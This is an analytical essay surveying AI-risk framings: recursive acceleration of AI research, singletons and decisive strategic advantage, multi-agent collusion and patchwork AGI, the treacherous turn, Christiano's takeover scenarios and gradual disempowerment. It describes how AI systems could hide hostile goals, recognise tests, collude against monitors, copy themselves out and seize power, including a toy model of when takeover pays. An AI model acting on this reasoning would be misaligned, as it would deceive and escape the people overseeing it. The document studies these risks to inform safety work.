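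Good's idea of an intelligence explosion already affects company policy. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress runs at twice the highest rate sustained before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. Chan and colleagues want governments to go further by placing auditors inside companies, limiting the speed of capability growth and preparing ways to shut down dangerous experiments.

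### Whether the acceleration will feed itself

METR's result shows that AI can speed up AI research, but not that the process will keep accelerating. In the simple model, a burst of extra AI labour might cut the first doubling from a year to six months, whatever the value of r. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take eight months and then eleven, and the acceleration fades. If r is 2, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

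Cotra argues that speeding up AI progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. Suppose that each used to supply half. For total progress to double while computing power grows at its old rate, software's contribution must triple. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, labour must increase ninefold to triple the rate of software improvement without more experiments.

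Cotra's final guess is a gain of about tenfold, which accounts for faster progress using up the easy ideas sooner. Staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about twelvefold. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the tenfold figure depends on the assumed importance of labour and the twelvefold figure is another self-report. Still, if the gain is close to that size, AI has become a large part of Anthropic's research workforce in about a year. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within another year.

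Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that readers had drawn from the findings. The report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. For the second conclusion, Davidson divides the feedback loop into stages:

1. More capable models do more research labour. Davidson now considers this link much stronger than before, since a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in labour.
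2. More labour increases total research effort, even without more computing power. The doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of experiments would cancel almost all the benefit. A shortage could still slow research later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs.
3. More research effort makes models more capable. Here Davidson sees only slightly more reason for optimism about growth, from the gains that reinforcement learning brought.

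He concludes it "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two or three times as fast, and thinks the world could not handle that.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He grants that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If his measure worked in the same way as r, its value would be between 0.1 and 0.2, well below the range that Davidson and Houlden gave in 2025. Each doubling of software quality would then take at least 16 times as long as the last.

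One argument in Naam's essay, published in September, was that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's report weakens that argument considerably. It has less effect on his argument about the strength of the loop, because even a weak loop can produce a temporary speed-up when a large amount of AI labour arrives at once. Naam also argues that companies may need better AI just to maintain the present pace. Cotra, who is far more worried, agrees that the gain from AI must keep growing for this reason, but they disagree about whether it will grow fast enough. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

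Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* suggests that the loop might weaken as it grows, because adding more AI agents to a problem also adds friction and repeated work. AI could therefore become central to research without setting off an explosion. This is the duplication effect in the economic models, and it matters most when AI labour grows much faster than the computing power available for experiments, as it seems to have done at Anthropic. METR saw figures that bear directly on the dispute, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but they are among the evidence Anthropic redacted.

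## One dominant machine or many systems

The fourth framing assumption is that a single machine will come to dominate all the others, and humanity with them. It combines three claims:

- The single-system claim: the first superintelligence will be one machine, not a group of machines that are superintelligent only together.
- The decisive-lead claim: one system, or the project that controls it, will get far enough ahead to dominate the rest of the world.
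- The one-at-a-time claim: people can make the world safe by making each AI system safe separately.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. A company might build the first superintelligence as one machine and sell copies to every government, so that nobody gains a decisive lead. A country might gain such a lead with a million specialised systems, none of them superintelligent. An engineer may test one chatbot at a time without having a view on whether anyone will dominate the world.

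The early texts give some support to the first two claims. Good wrote of "the first ultraintelligent machine", although he expected others to follow it. Cade, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, described a race between nations that ends with one authority ruling the Earth. Turing described many machines that improve by talking to one another. None of the three asked whether machines that are safe on their own would also be safe together.

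### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom introduced the modern vocabulary for the decisive-lead claim. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation.

A superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a moral code that people everywhere enforce on one another. Bostrom wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A world with billions of AI systems under one effective government would therefore be a singleton.

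Bostrom thought that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He pointed to the long historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies, and described a breakthrough in AI as only one of several routes. A singleton could end arms races, but if it went bad, no outside society would be left to compete with it or take in its refugees.

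In *Superintelligence*, the main route to one dominant machine is for a single project to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014) summarises the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for an online reading group. A project has this advantage when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient for complete world domination". Whether it gets that far depends on its lead over its rivals. A faster takeoff widens the lead, while the spread of ideas narrows it. Bostrom found that past leading projects were ahead by a few months to a few years.

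He also expected a superintelligent machine to be more likely than a group of people to use such an advantage to form a singleton. One of Grace's readers illustrated this with the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. A government would probably have refused a gamble that might destroy it, even for a 50% chance of ruling the world, but a machine that was not averse to risk might accept.

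### How a lead becomes decisive

Suppose that two projects improve at the same steady rate and one is ahead in time. The ratio of their capabilities is

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every six months, a project with a three-month lead is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same three-month lead spans six and a half doublings, and the project is about 90 times as capable.

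In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The last column of the table shows how long a lead that would take.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a three-month lead | Lead needed for a 10,000-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.4 times | 6.6 years |
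| Two months | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| Two weeks | 90 times | 6 months |
| One week | 8,000 times | 3 months |

The decisive-lead claim therefore depends heavily on explosive growth. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, gives Bostrom's three categories of takeoff: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A project three months ahead would complete a fast takeoff before its rival began one, but the same lead would hardly matter in a slow takeoff.

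Christiano's threshold may be too high. Another of Grace's readers objected that a project would not need to outproduce the world if it could defeat the armies of the northern hemisphere or steal what others produced. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let it steal theirs. Other readers cited Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew empires of millions with a few hundred Spaniards each. Those conquests depended heavily on disease and many local allies, but the example is still relevant. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied that a machine could also find allies, by advising one side in a human war and ending up in charge.

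The threshold is also lower for richer projects. By Christiano's arithmetic, a project with a $100 billion budget would need only a hundredfold gain, which is roughly what a three-month lead gives if capability doubles every two weeks.

But the formula assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. In practice, employees change jobs, spies steal designs, and companies sell access to their best models. Christiano pointed out that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology because it is worth more when more people use it. Kokotajlo argued from historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a project could win without explosive growth. If AI made technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough, partly because the leader could hoard its discoveries. This argument fails if secrets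 also leak ten times as fast. Kokotajlo later added a note that the original argument had "made a big mistake", so it is weak support for a decisive lead under gradual progress.

The decisive-lead claim has nevertheless entered arguments about national policy. "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will confer a military advantage perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and warns that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". Cade described a similar race between nations, but expected the winning country to lose control to its own machine.

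### What a second machine changes

Some theorists assume that the machine has a decisive advantage. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks when an AGI would rather seize power than remain under human control. He models one AGI and one human authority, and assumes that any takeover attempt succeeds.

Suppose the AGI earns a reward of 1 at every step, values each later step 1 percent less than the one before, and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown at each step. If it complies, its expected reward is

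1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50

If it takes over at once, it loses C and then collects its reward forever, for a total value of 99 − C. It therefore gains by taking over if C is below about 49.

The result changes if the takeover attempt can fail. If the chance of success is q and failure means shutdown, an attempt is worth 99q − C. When q is less than about 51 percent, the AGI does better to comply even if C is zero. Other AI systems could bring q below that level by defending people, or raise q by joining the takeover. Saklakov mentions that two misaligned AGIs might cooperate against humans or compete, but leaves the analysis to future work.

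Omohundro's chess robot became a standard example of a lone machine resisting its owners, but he favoured a large ecology of AI systems and people under a shared constitution. In a 2007 talk that one of Grace's readers transcribed, he said people would probably be too slow to monitor the machines, but "AIs could monitor AIs".

### Drexler's services and Ngo's objections

Drexler's alternative to the single machine starts from how people produce AI. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, Drexler (2019) describes AI systems as products of research and development that perform tasks, or provide services. Research and development is also a collection of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it. The resulting tools then help build better tools for developing AI. This is Good's feedback loop, but it doesn't require any machine to redesign itself.

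Suppose a hospital wants a program to schedule its operating theatres and none exists. In the traditional picture, a general machine learns the job. In Drexler's, one service gathers the data, another designs and trains a scheduler, and a third tests it. The hospital receives a scheduler that can do nothing else. Drexler said that "comprehensive" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) plays the role that "general" plays in AGI, because the general ability lies in the whole system, which can develop whatever new service somebody wants.

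The book-length version, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), traces the older picture to an idealised model of human decision makers that writers on superintelligence had applied to machines. Drexler accepted that people could build agents. In a passage quoted in the forum reference article *Comprehensive AI Services*, he called them one class of product "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress". If he is right, people could have superintelligent engineering and medicine without building a superintelligent agent.

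The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, agreed in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that AI services would become superhuman in many ways before anyone built a single superhuman AI. But he thought the model might describe the early years of AI well but not the dangerous period, and that Drexler had underestimated how far the services would converge into something like one goal-directed agent. Commercial incentives support Ngo on convergence. A customer who has to pass work between fifty services will pay for one that manages the rest, and that service must keep track of the overall aim.

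A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2. The language models that followed can translate, write programs and answer legal questions, tasks that in Drexler's picture would have been divided among separate products. In 2023, a reader of the forum essay *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argued that AI was moving towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity, and that GPT-4 was already more unified than Drexler's writing suggested.

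Events have supported Drexler's critics on specialisation but not on the number of systems. One general model now runs as many separate instances, each with its own task and often directed by another instance. Drexler has conceded that language models differ from anything he anticipated, but maintains that his abstract model of how people develop and organise AI fits them well.

### Counting the people as well as the machines

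Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classified the problem by the number of people as well as the number of AI systems. They treated the relationship as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more systems. Their terms give the number of people first and the number of systems second. They counted a company or government as one person if it is united enough to act as one. The table gives illustrative examples.

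| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One person or institution | Single/single: a lawyer asks an assistant to draft a contract | Single/multi: a port authority runs hundreds of cranes and vehicles |
| Several people or institutions | Multi/single: rival ministries share one planning system | Multi/multi: banks send trading programs into the same market |

They found that most technical work on catastrophic risk had dealt with the single/single case. They thought this was understandable, because that case is conceptually simpler and getting one system to do what one person wants is already hard. But they argued that success there would quickly create the other cases, a prediction they called the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders would demand a share in the control of any powerful system, and its creators, who may never have expected to succeed, would disagree about how to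 use it. The creators would also have reason to sell copies, and competitors would build their own versions.

The multiplicity thesis conflicts with the decisive-lead claim because it assumes that the creators do not shut everyone else out first. They might do so if capability doubled every week, but they could hardly do so if it doubled every six months.

One of Critch and Krueger's scenarios counts against the one-at-a-time claim. Group A runs a powerful system that humans can still control because it lacks one key ability. Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability. Group A's system finds the algorithm, adopts it and becomes too powerful to stop. Each group could have tested its own product honestly and found nothing alarming.

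Critch and Krueger thought it wise to study the multi/multi case in technical detail before the world needs solutions, though they did not predict whether people would manage to use such systems safely without those solutions. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gives some reason for optimism. Countries agreed to ban the gases that were damaging the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, which was quick for a treaty but is longer than large language models have existed. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices, is a less hopeful precedent, and it is the better guide to systems that act faster than people can confer.

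### How groups of agents fail

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted failures among AI agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate or compete. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but still fail to cooperate. Two self-driving cars meeting head-on are both trying to avoid a crash, but if one swerves to its left and the other to its right, they collide. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as the AI systems of two hostile armies might. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete.

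They also identified seven factors that can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another does not, and may bluff or deceive.
- Network effects: a small error or a change in who talks to whom spreads through the whole group.
- Selection pressures: competition rewards agents with undesirable habits, such as aggression.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops.
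- Commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats that they then have to carry out.
- Emergent agency: harmless parts combine into a group with new abilities or goals.
- Multi-agent security: attackers can use swarms of agents, or pass from one compromised agent to the next.

Alignment does little to prevent conflict. If two governments want the same island, two perfectly obedient systems will fight over it. Alignment may not prevent collusion either. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language models acting for competing firms learned to divide markets between them without being instructed to collude.

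A simple example shows why the agents might do this. Two firms sell water, which costs them nothing, in two identical towns. In each town the price is 120 minus the number of barrels on sale. If the firms compete in both towns, each sells 40 barrels per town at a price of 40 and earns 3,200 in total. If each firm keeps to one town, it sells 60 barrels there at a price of 60 and earns 3,600. Both agents have raised profits, as their owners asked, but customers pay 50 percent more. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the problem, because each would look like a competent seller.

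Pierucci and colleagues add that groups of language models can develop a collective bias that the models do not show on their own. Much of this evidence comes from simulations, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell how well such simulations match the real world. The market example needs less support from simulations, because human firms have long divided markets among themselves.

Hammond and colleagues complain that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They also note that many proposals for safer AI already involve several systems, such as having one model check another, which fails if the two collude.

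### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind challenged the claim that AGI will be a single system. They proposed that AGI may first appear as a patchwork, a network of agents that each fall short of general intelligence but can together do everything a person can.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A receives the request and divides it up. Agent B searches for news and company filings, agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, and agent D writes code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. The researchers expect businesses to build such networks because the best general model is too expensive for most jobs, and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Common protocols that let agents find and instruct one another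 would make this easier.

A patchwork AGI is never released, so nobody can test it before release. The network might gain abilities slowly, or it might gain them suddenly if somebody introduces a better program for assigning the work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They would also count a network that includes people as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the network set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow jobs.

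They propose four layers of defence: the design of the market in which agents trade services, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They would cut the market off from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure, and have a person check the agents' outputs before they affected the outside world. These checks would remove much of the speed that companies buy agents for, so a firm would probably adopt them only if its competitors had to do the same.

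The argument from complementary skills has weakened since December 2025. Tomašev and colleagues cited evidence that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. Models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a single model could do all four jobs in the financial report. The argument from cost still holds, because a company has no reason to pay for the strongest model to copy figures out of a filing. So a patchwork may be the cheapest form of AGI, even if it isn't the first.

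### Whether current methods assume one system

Tomašev and colleagues also claim that researchers developed most current safety methods "with a single powerful A(G)I entity in mind". Their examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI.

Training from human feedback relies on a program that learns from raters' choices how to score answers. The score depends on the request and the answer:

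score = f(request, answer)

The formula does not represent what other systems are doing. Suppose a driver asks how to avoid a traffic jam. If the model suggests a quiet side street, a rater will approve. But if 10,000 drivers get the same answer that evening, the side street jams too, and no rater sees 10,000 conversations at once. Tomašev and colleagues are right to the extent that the method judges each answer as though its effects did not depend on the other answers.

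Reinforcement learning from human feedback does not depend on the first AGI being a single machine, or on anyone building AGI at all. Companies use it because it makes chatbots more helpful. They could also apply it to several agents by having raters score their joint work, although it would then be harder to tell which agent deserved the credit.

The claim is less convincing for constitutional AI, in which a company writes down principles and a model uses them to judge and revise answers. A constitution can include rules about other systems. For example, it can require a model to refuse a price-fixing agreement, or to report an agent that tries to evade monitoring, even if that agent is a copy of itself. But it cannot bind models from other companies, and a model may follow every rule without detecting that its work is one step in a harmful process.

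Written rules may also fail when agents have an incentive to break them. Pierucci and colleagues report that instructing agents not to collude may fail when they benefit from colluding, whereas outside enforcement while the agents are running can reduce collusion. Training a model on a constitution affects it more deeply than an instruction in a prompt does, so this result is at most suggestive about models trained that way.

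The habit of working on one system at a time probably owes little to Good or Cade. Hammond and colleagues give a simpler reason, that a single system is the easier problem and nobody has solved it yet. By the difference test, engineers would have started there anyway. MIRI's 2014 agenda is an exception, because MIRI expected the first generally intelligent system to create a superintelligence and so determine the outcome for everyone. If so, aligning one system could be enough.

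### One model in many copies

The world now contains either a few AI systems or millions, depending on how one counts copies. Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer can spread the huge cost of training a model over millions of instances. Critch and Krueger allow that it may be useful in some situations to describe AI as one composite system, and in others as many interacting ones.

Copies of a model under different owners are rivals. One may negotiate for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller. Grace made the general point in 2014 that the instances of an AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties control them and they do not act as a unit.

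The copies behave much more like one system when they make errors. Suppose a company has three AI reviewers check a program, and each misses 10 percent of dangerous faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a fault only 0.1 percent of the time. If they are copies with the same blind spots, all three miss it 10 percent of the time, which is no better than using one reviewer. Shared blind spots are a problem for Omohundro's hope that AIs could monitor AIs, and for the layered defences of Tomašev and colleagues, which work only if the layers tend to fail separately. Copying also has a benefit, because testers who find a fault in one copy can repair it in all of them.

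Tomašev and colleagues mention that using copies of one base model may reduce misalignment within a group of agents. This is an advantage for an owner who wants the agents to work together, but a danger for a society that relies on them to keep one another in check.

Copies of a model could take power as one agent if they shared an aim that outlasted their separate instructions. They might not even need to communicate, because in the prisoner's dilemma that MIRI studied, a program facing its exact copy can infer that the copy will make the same choice. Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers this case, since he allowed that agents with the same fundamental values could together form one. Dividing the copies among many owners would then offer little protection. If the copies instead take their aims from whoever is employing them, as the blackmail experiments partly suggest, companies would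 still compete even if every company in the world used the same model.

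## Sudden takeover or gradual loss of control

The fifth framing assumption is that catastrophe will come as one identifiable event in which machines seize control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes a clear statement of this assumption by the philosopher Toby Ord, who held that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". The assumption is about how people lose control, not how fast AI improves.

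| | People lose control in one event | People lose control by degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | After forty years of reliable service, the systems that run a country's army stop obeying | Over forty years, ministries and companies hand one decision after another to AI systems |
| Fast progress | A model that improved enormously in a month escapes and defeats its makers | Within two years, governments afraid of their rivals put AI systems in charge of most offices |

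Good's 1970 story describes a gradual loss of control, in which the operators lose their power one recommendation at a time. A sudden takeover usually involves a machine that behaves well until it can take control, and Bostrom gave the best-known reasons for expecting such a machine.

### The treacherous turn

In a passage of *Superintelligence*, available as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines decades of gradual automation. Driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians, but better software causes fewer accidents, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. A research group then tests a much more general system in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The system behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so the researchers let it out, with fatal results. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. The reasoning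 runs as follows:

1. The system has a goal that its makers do not share, and it understands that they would change it or switch it off if they knew.
2. While it is weak, it gets more of what it wants by cooperating than by fighting.
3. As it grows more capable, it becomes more useful and better at predicting what its testers hope to see, so its record improves.
4. At some point it can take what it wants by force and resist being switched off, and it no longer has a reason to cooperate.
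5. It acts without warning, because a warning would lower its chances.

*Treacherous Turn*, a reference article on the Alignment Forum, treats the two abilities in step 4 as separate thresholds. A system might therefore be able to resist shutdown while still needing people for everything else.

The turn can be abrupt even if the system improves smoothly. Suppose that cooperation is worth 10 to the system, a successful takeover 100 and a failed one nothing. The system does better to cooperate until its chance of success passes 10 percent, and then does better to attack. If the chance starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year, the system cooperates for ten years and then attacks. A patient system would wait for better odds, but its behaviour would give no more warning.

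If this reasoning is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety. Suppose one system in five hides a hostile goal and harmless systems always pass. If the hostile ones recognise every test and pass too, a system that has passed a thousand tests still has a 20 percent chance of being hostile. If they recognise only half the tests and fail the rest, one pass lowers the chance to 11 percent, and five independent passes lower it to under 1 percent. A few tests that a system cannot distinguish from real use therefore provide better evidence of safety than any number of tests it can recognise.

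Models already have part of what a treacherous turn requires. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Paul Christiano said in a November lecture that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. A treacherous turn also requires a goal that persists across tasks, and the evidence that models have such goals is much weaker.

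Bostrom described two variants that would be even harder to catch. In one, a system with the goal of making its sponsor happy is sincerely helpful for years, until it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. A test for deception would find nothing during those years because the system would not be deceiving anyone. In the other, a system that pursues its goal without regard for its own survival deliberately malfunctions in a reassuring way. The engineers who study the failure draw the wrong lesson and place more trust in the system's successor, which has a similar goal.

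In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can learn from their mistakes only while a system is too weak to take over, and that their methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough. They compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can reach to repair. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. In the story that illustrates their argument, a model copies itself out of its developer's computers and works in secret before it releases an engineered disease.

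The comparison with space probes is fair about how serious a failure would be, but engineers also learn a great deal from earlier probes. They would learn much less from earlier AI systems if those systems had lasting goals and hid them. The argument that there is only one attempt, and that failing it would be fatal, is much stronger in that case, though a method that works on weak systems could also fail on strong ones that hide nothing.

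### A whimper and a bang

Christiano argued in 2018 that progress would be gradual. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he wrote that the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system takes its creators by surprise, was "probably not what failure will look like". He described two other ways things could go wrong.

In the first, society gets what it can measure. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is good at achieving goals that people can check quickly. It can find out which message persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Police forces can use it to reduce reported crime, which is easier than preventing crime and can also be done by suppressing complaints. Companies can use it to raise profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

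In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people will correct such measures for a while, but the corrections will eventually become too complicated for unaided human reasoning. They too will then depend on trial and error towards some measurable goal. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because they really will be getting richer. A country that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily.

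The second way begins with training, which tries out a vast number of patterns of behaviour and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system will score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often such systems would appear. He was somewhat reassured that training changes a system in small steps, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to scheme. But if influence-seeking systems did appear, favouring the ones that "seem nice" would only train them to give that impression.

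These systems would at first make themselves useful, as in Bostrom's story. They would stop obeying once society depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. This would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail and disrupt others, and those seeking influence would then gain more by securing it than by continuing to obey. Christiano called this "going out with a bang", and it requires neither a single dominant machine nor a plan agreed in advance. He also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that the machines ignore it.

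In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that such phrasing misled readers. A journalist at Vox had taken the scenarios to involve no robot armies, but Shulman thought AI systems would end up controlling military force in both. Christiano largely agreed. He expected the robot takeover to follow the gradual "whimper" quickly, perhaps after about a year. He had focused on the earlier period because it was the last time people could prevent the outcome.

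By this account, a gradual loss of control and a sudden takeover can be two stages of one catastrophe. Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, from the later time when AI systems are visibly in charge. He doubts that humans will lose control at a single moment, even if AI improves very fast.

### Christiano's warning of November 2026

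In *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that if AI improved fast enough, his expectations would be closer to the caricature of a sudden AI takeover, with the same problems arising inside one AI company instead of across the world. By late 2026, he thought progress that fast was likely enough to plan for.

He gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened the lectures with the claim he considered most important, that the next three years carry "a high risk of an AI takeover". He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In 2019 his median expectation had been that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

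In an interview a week later, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if nobody slows down. He thought the risk of takeover in that year was more like 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher than 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also doubted that any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

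These figures are one expert's judgement and are not based on a calculation. Christiano's warning is harder to dismiss as salesmanship because he had just joined OpenAI's board and was asking companies like OpenAI to pause research on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, a rival could steal a superintelligence, and its makers could no longer risk slowing down when they saw it misbehave. "I think they should stop that right now," he said of the algorithm research, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

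Christiano defined a takeover by its result. AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The takeover he fears would be fast, but people might not recognise it while it was happening. In the second lecture, which Gibbs describes, he said that an AI system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, an ordinary person could not tell whether the trouble came from the AI, from a government abusing it or from a technology company.

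### Collapse without a takeover

Kasirzadeh describes how AI could cause a catastrophe without any machine taking over. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary AI systems each cause smaller disruptions in particular parts of society. These disruptions gradually weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which a single superintelligence causes abrupt, large-scale events that affect all of society at once and lead to human extinction or a permanent decline.

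Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments and companies watch everyone. Then a cyberattack that uses AI cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments cannot organise a joint response because nobody trusts what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

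This catastrophe also ends suddenly, but the blackout does so much damage only because of what came before. A society with working institutions might have survived the same attack. If Kasirzadeh is right, research on misinformation and surveillance can count as AI safety even for people who limit the field to preventing catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a local crisis can become global, but most of the world's economies recovered within a few years, so the claim that the collapse would be unrecoverable needs more support.

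### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of gradual loss. It suggests that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less visible reason, which may matter more, is that these institutions have always needed human work and thought to function. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, that reason disappears.

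Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and wages have made up about 60 percent of national income for over a century. Shops sell coffee to people because people have money, which most of them have because somebody needs their work. Once machines replace the workers, less money reaches people, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to competitors that did not. Expecting automation can make it happen faster, because students and employers stop investing in skills that machines may soon have.

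Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income. Rentier states depend less on taxes and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Even dictators have so far needed police and soldiers who might refuse an order, but an automated security force would remove that limit.

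Harmful ideologies have spread many times, but one that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems can spread does not depend on human followers. A mild early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's chatbot displayed in 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney entered the text that companies use to train later models, and models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

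Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not keep each other in check, because a remedy in one can increase the danger in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, people have money again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control that could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure land, energy or food. They consider either a catastrophe if it is permanent, and say that nobody has a plausible concrete plan to stop the process.

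### Would people notice, and could they stop it?

Critics of the account often start from who owns capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum essay from August 2025, accepts that people will no longer earn wages but points out that some will own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they earn something, governments can tax it. Owners can also have capable AI systems invest for them.

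This is a good argument about income but a weaker one about control. Christiano had already described investors who "own" ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they affect the world. Kulveit and colleagues note that English landowners began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also depend on the state enforcing them, which in this account it has less and less reason to do. The British monarchy shows that formal authority can long outlive real power, although English kings lost much of that power abruptly, through civil war and revolution.

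The essay also argues that aligned systems would warn people in time. A few dozen people lead the governments and companies that matter most. If developers have solved alignment, these leaders can ask truthful AI assistants whether they are about to lose control. If so, the leaders will have every reason to cooperate to prevent it.

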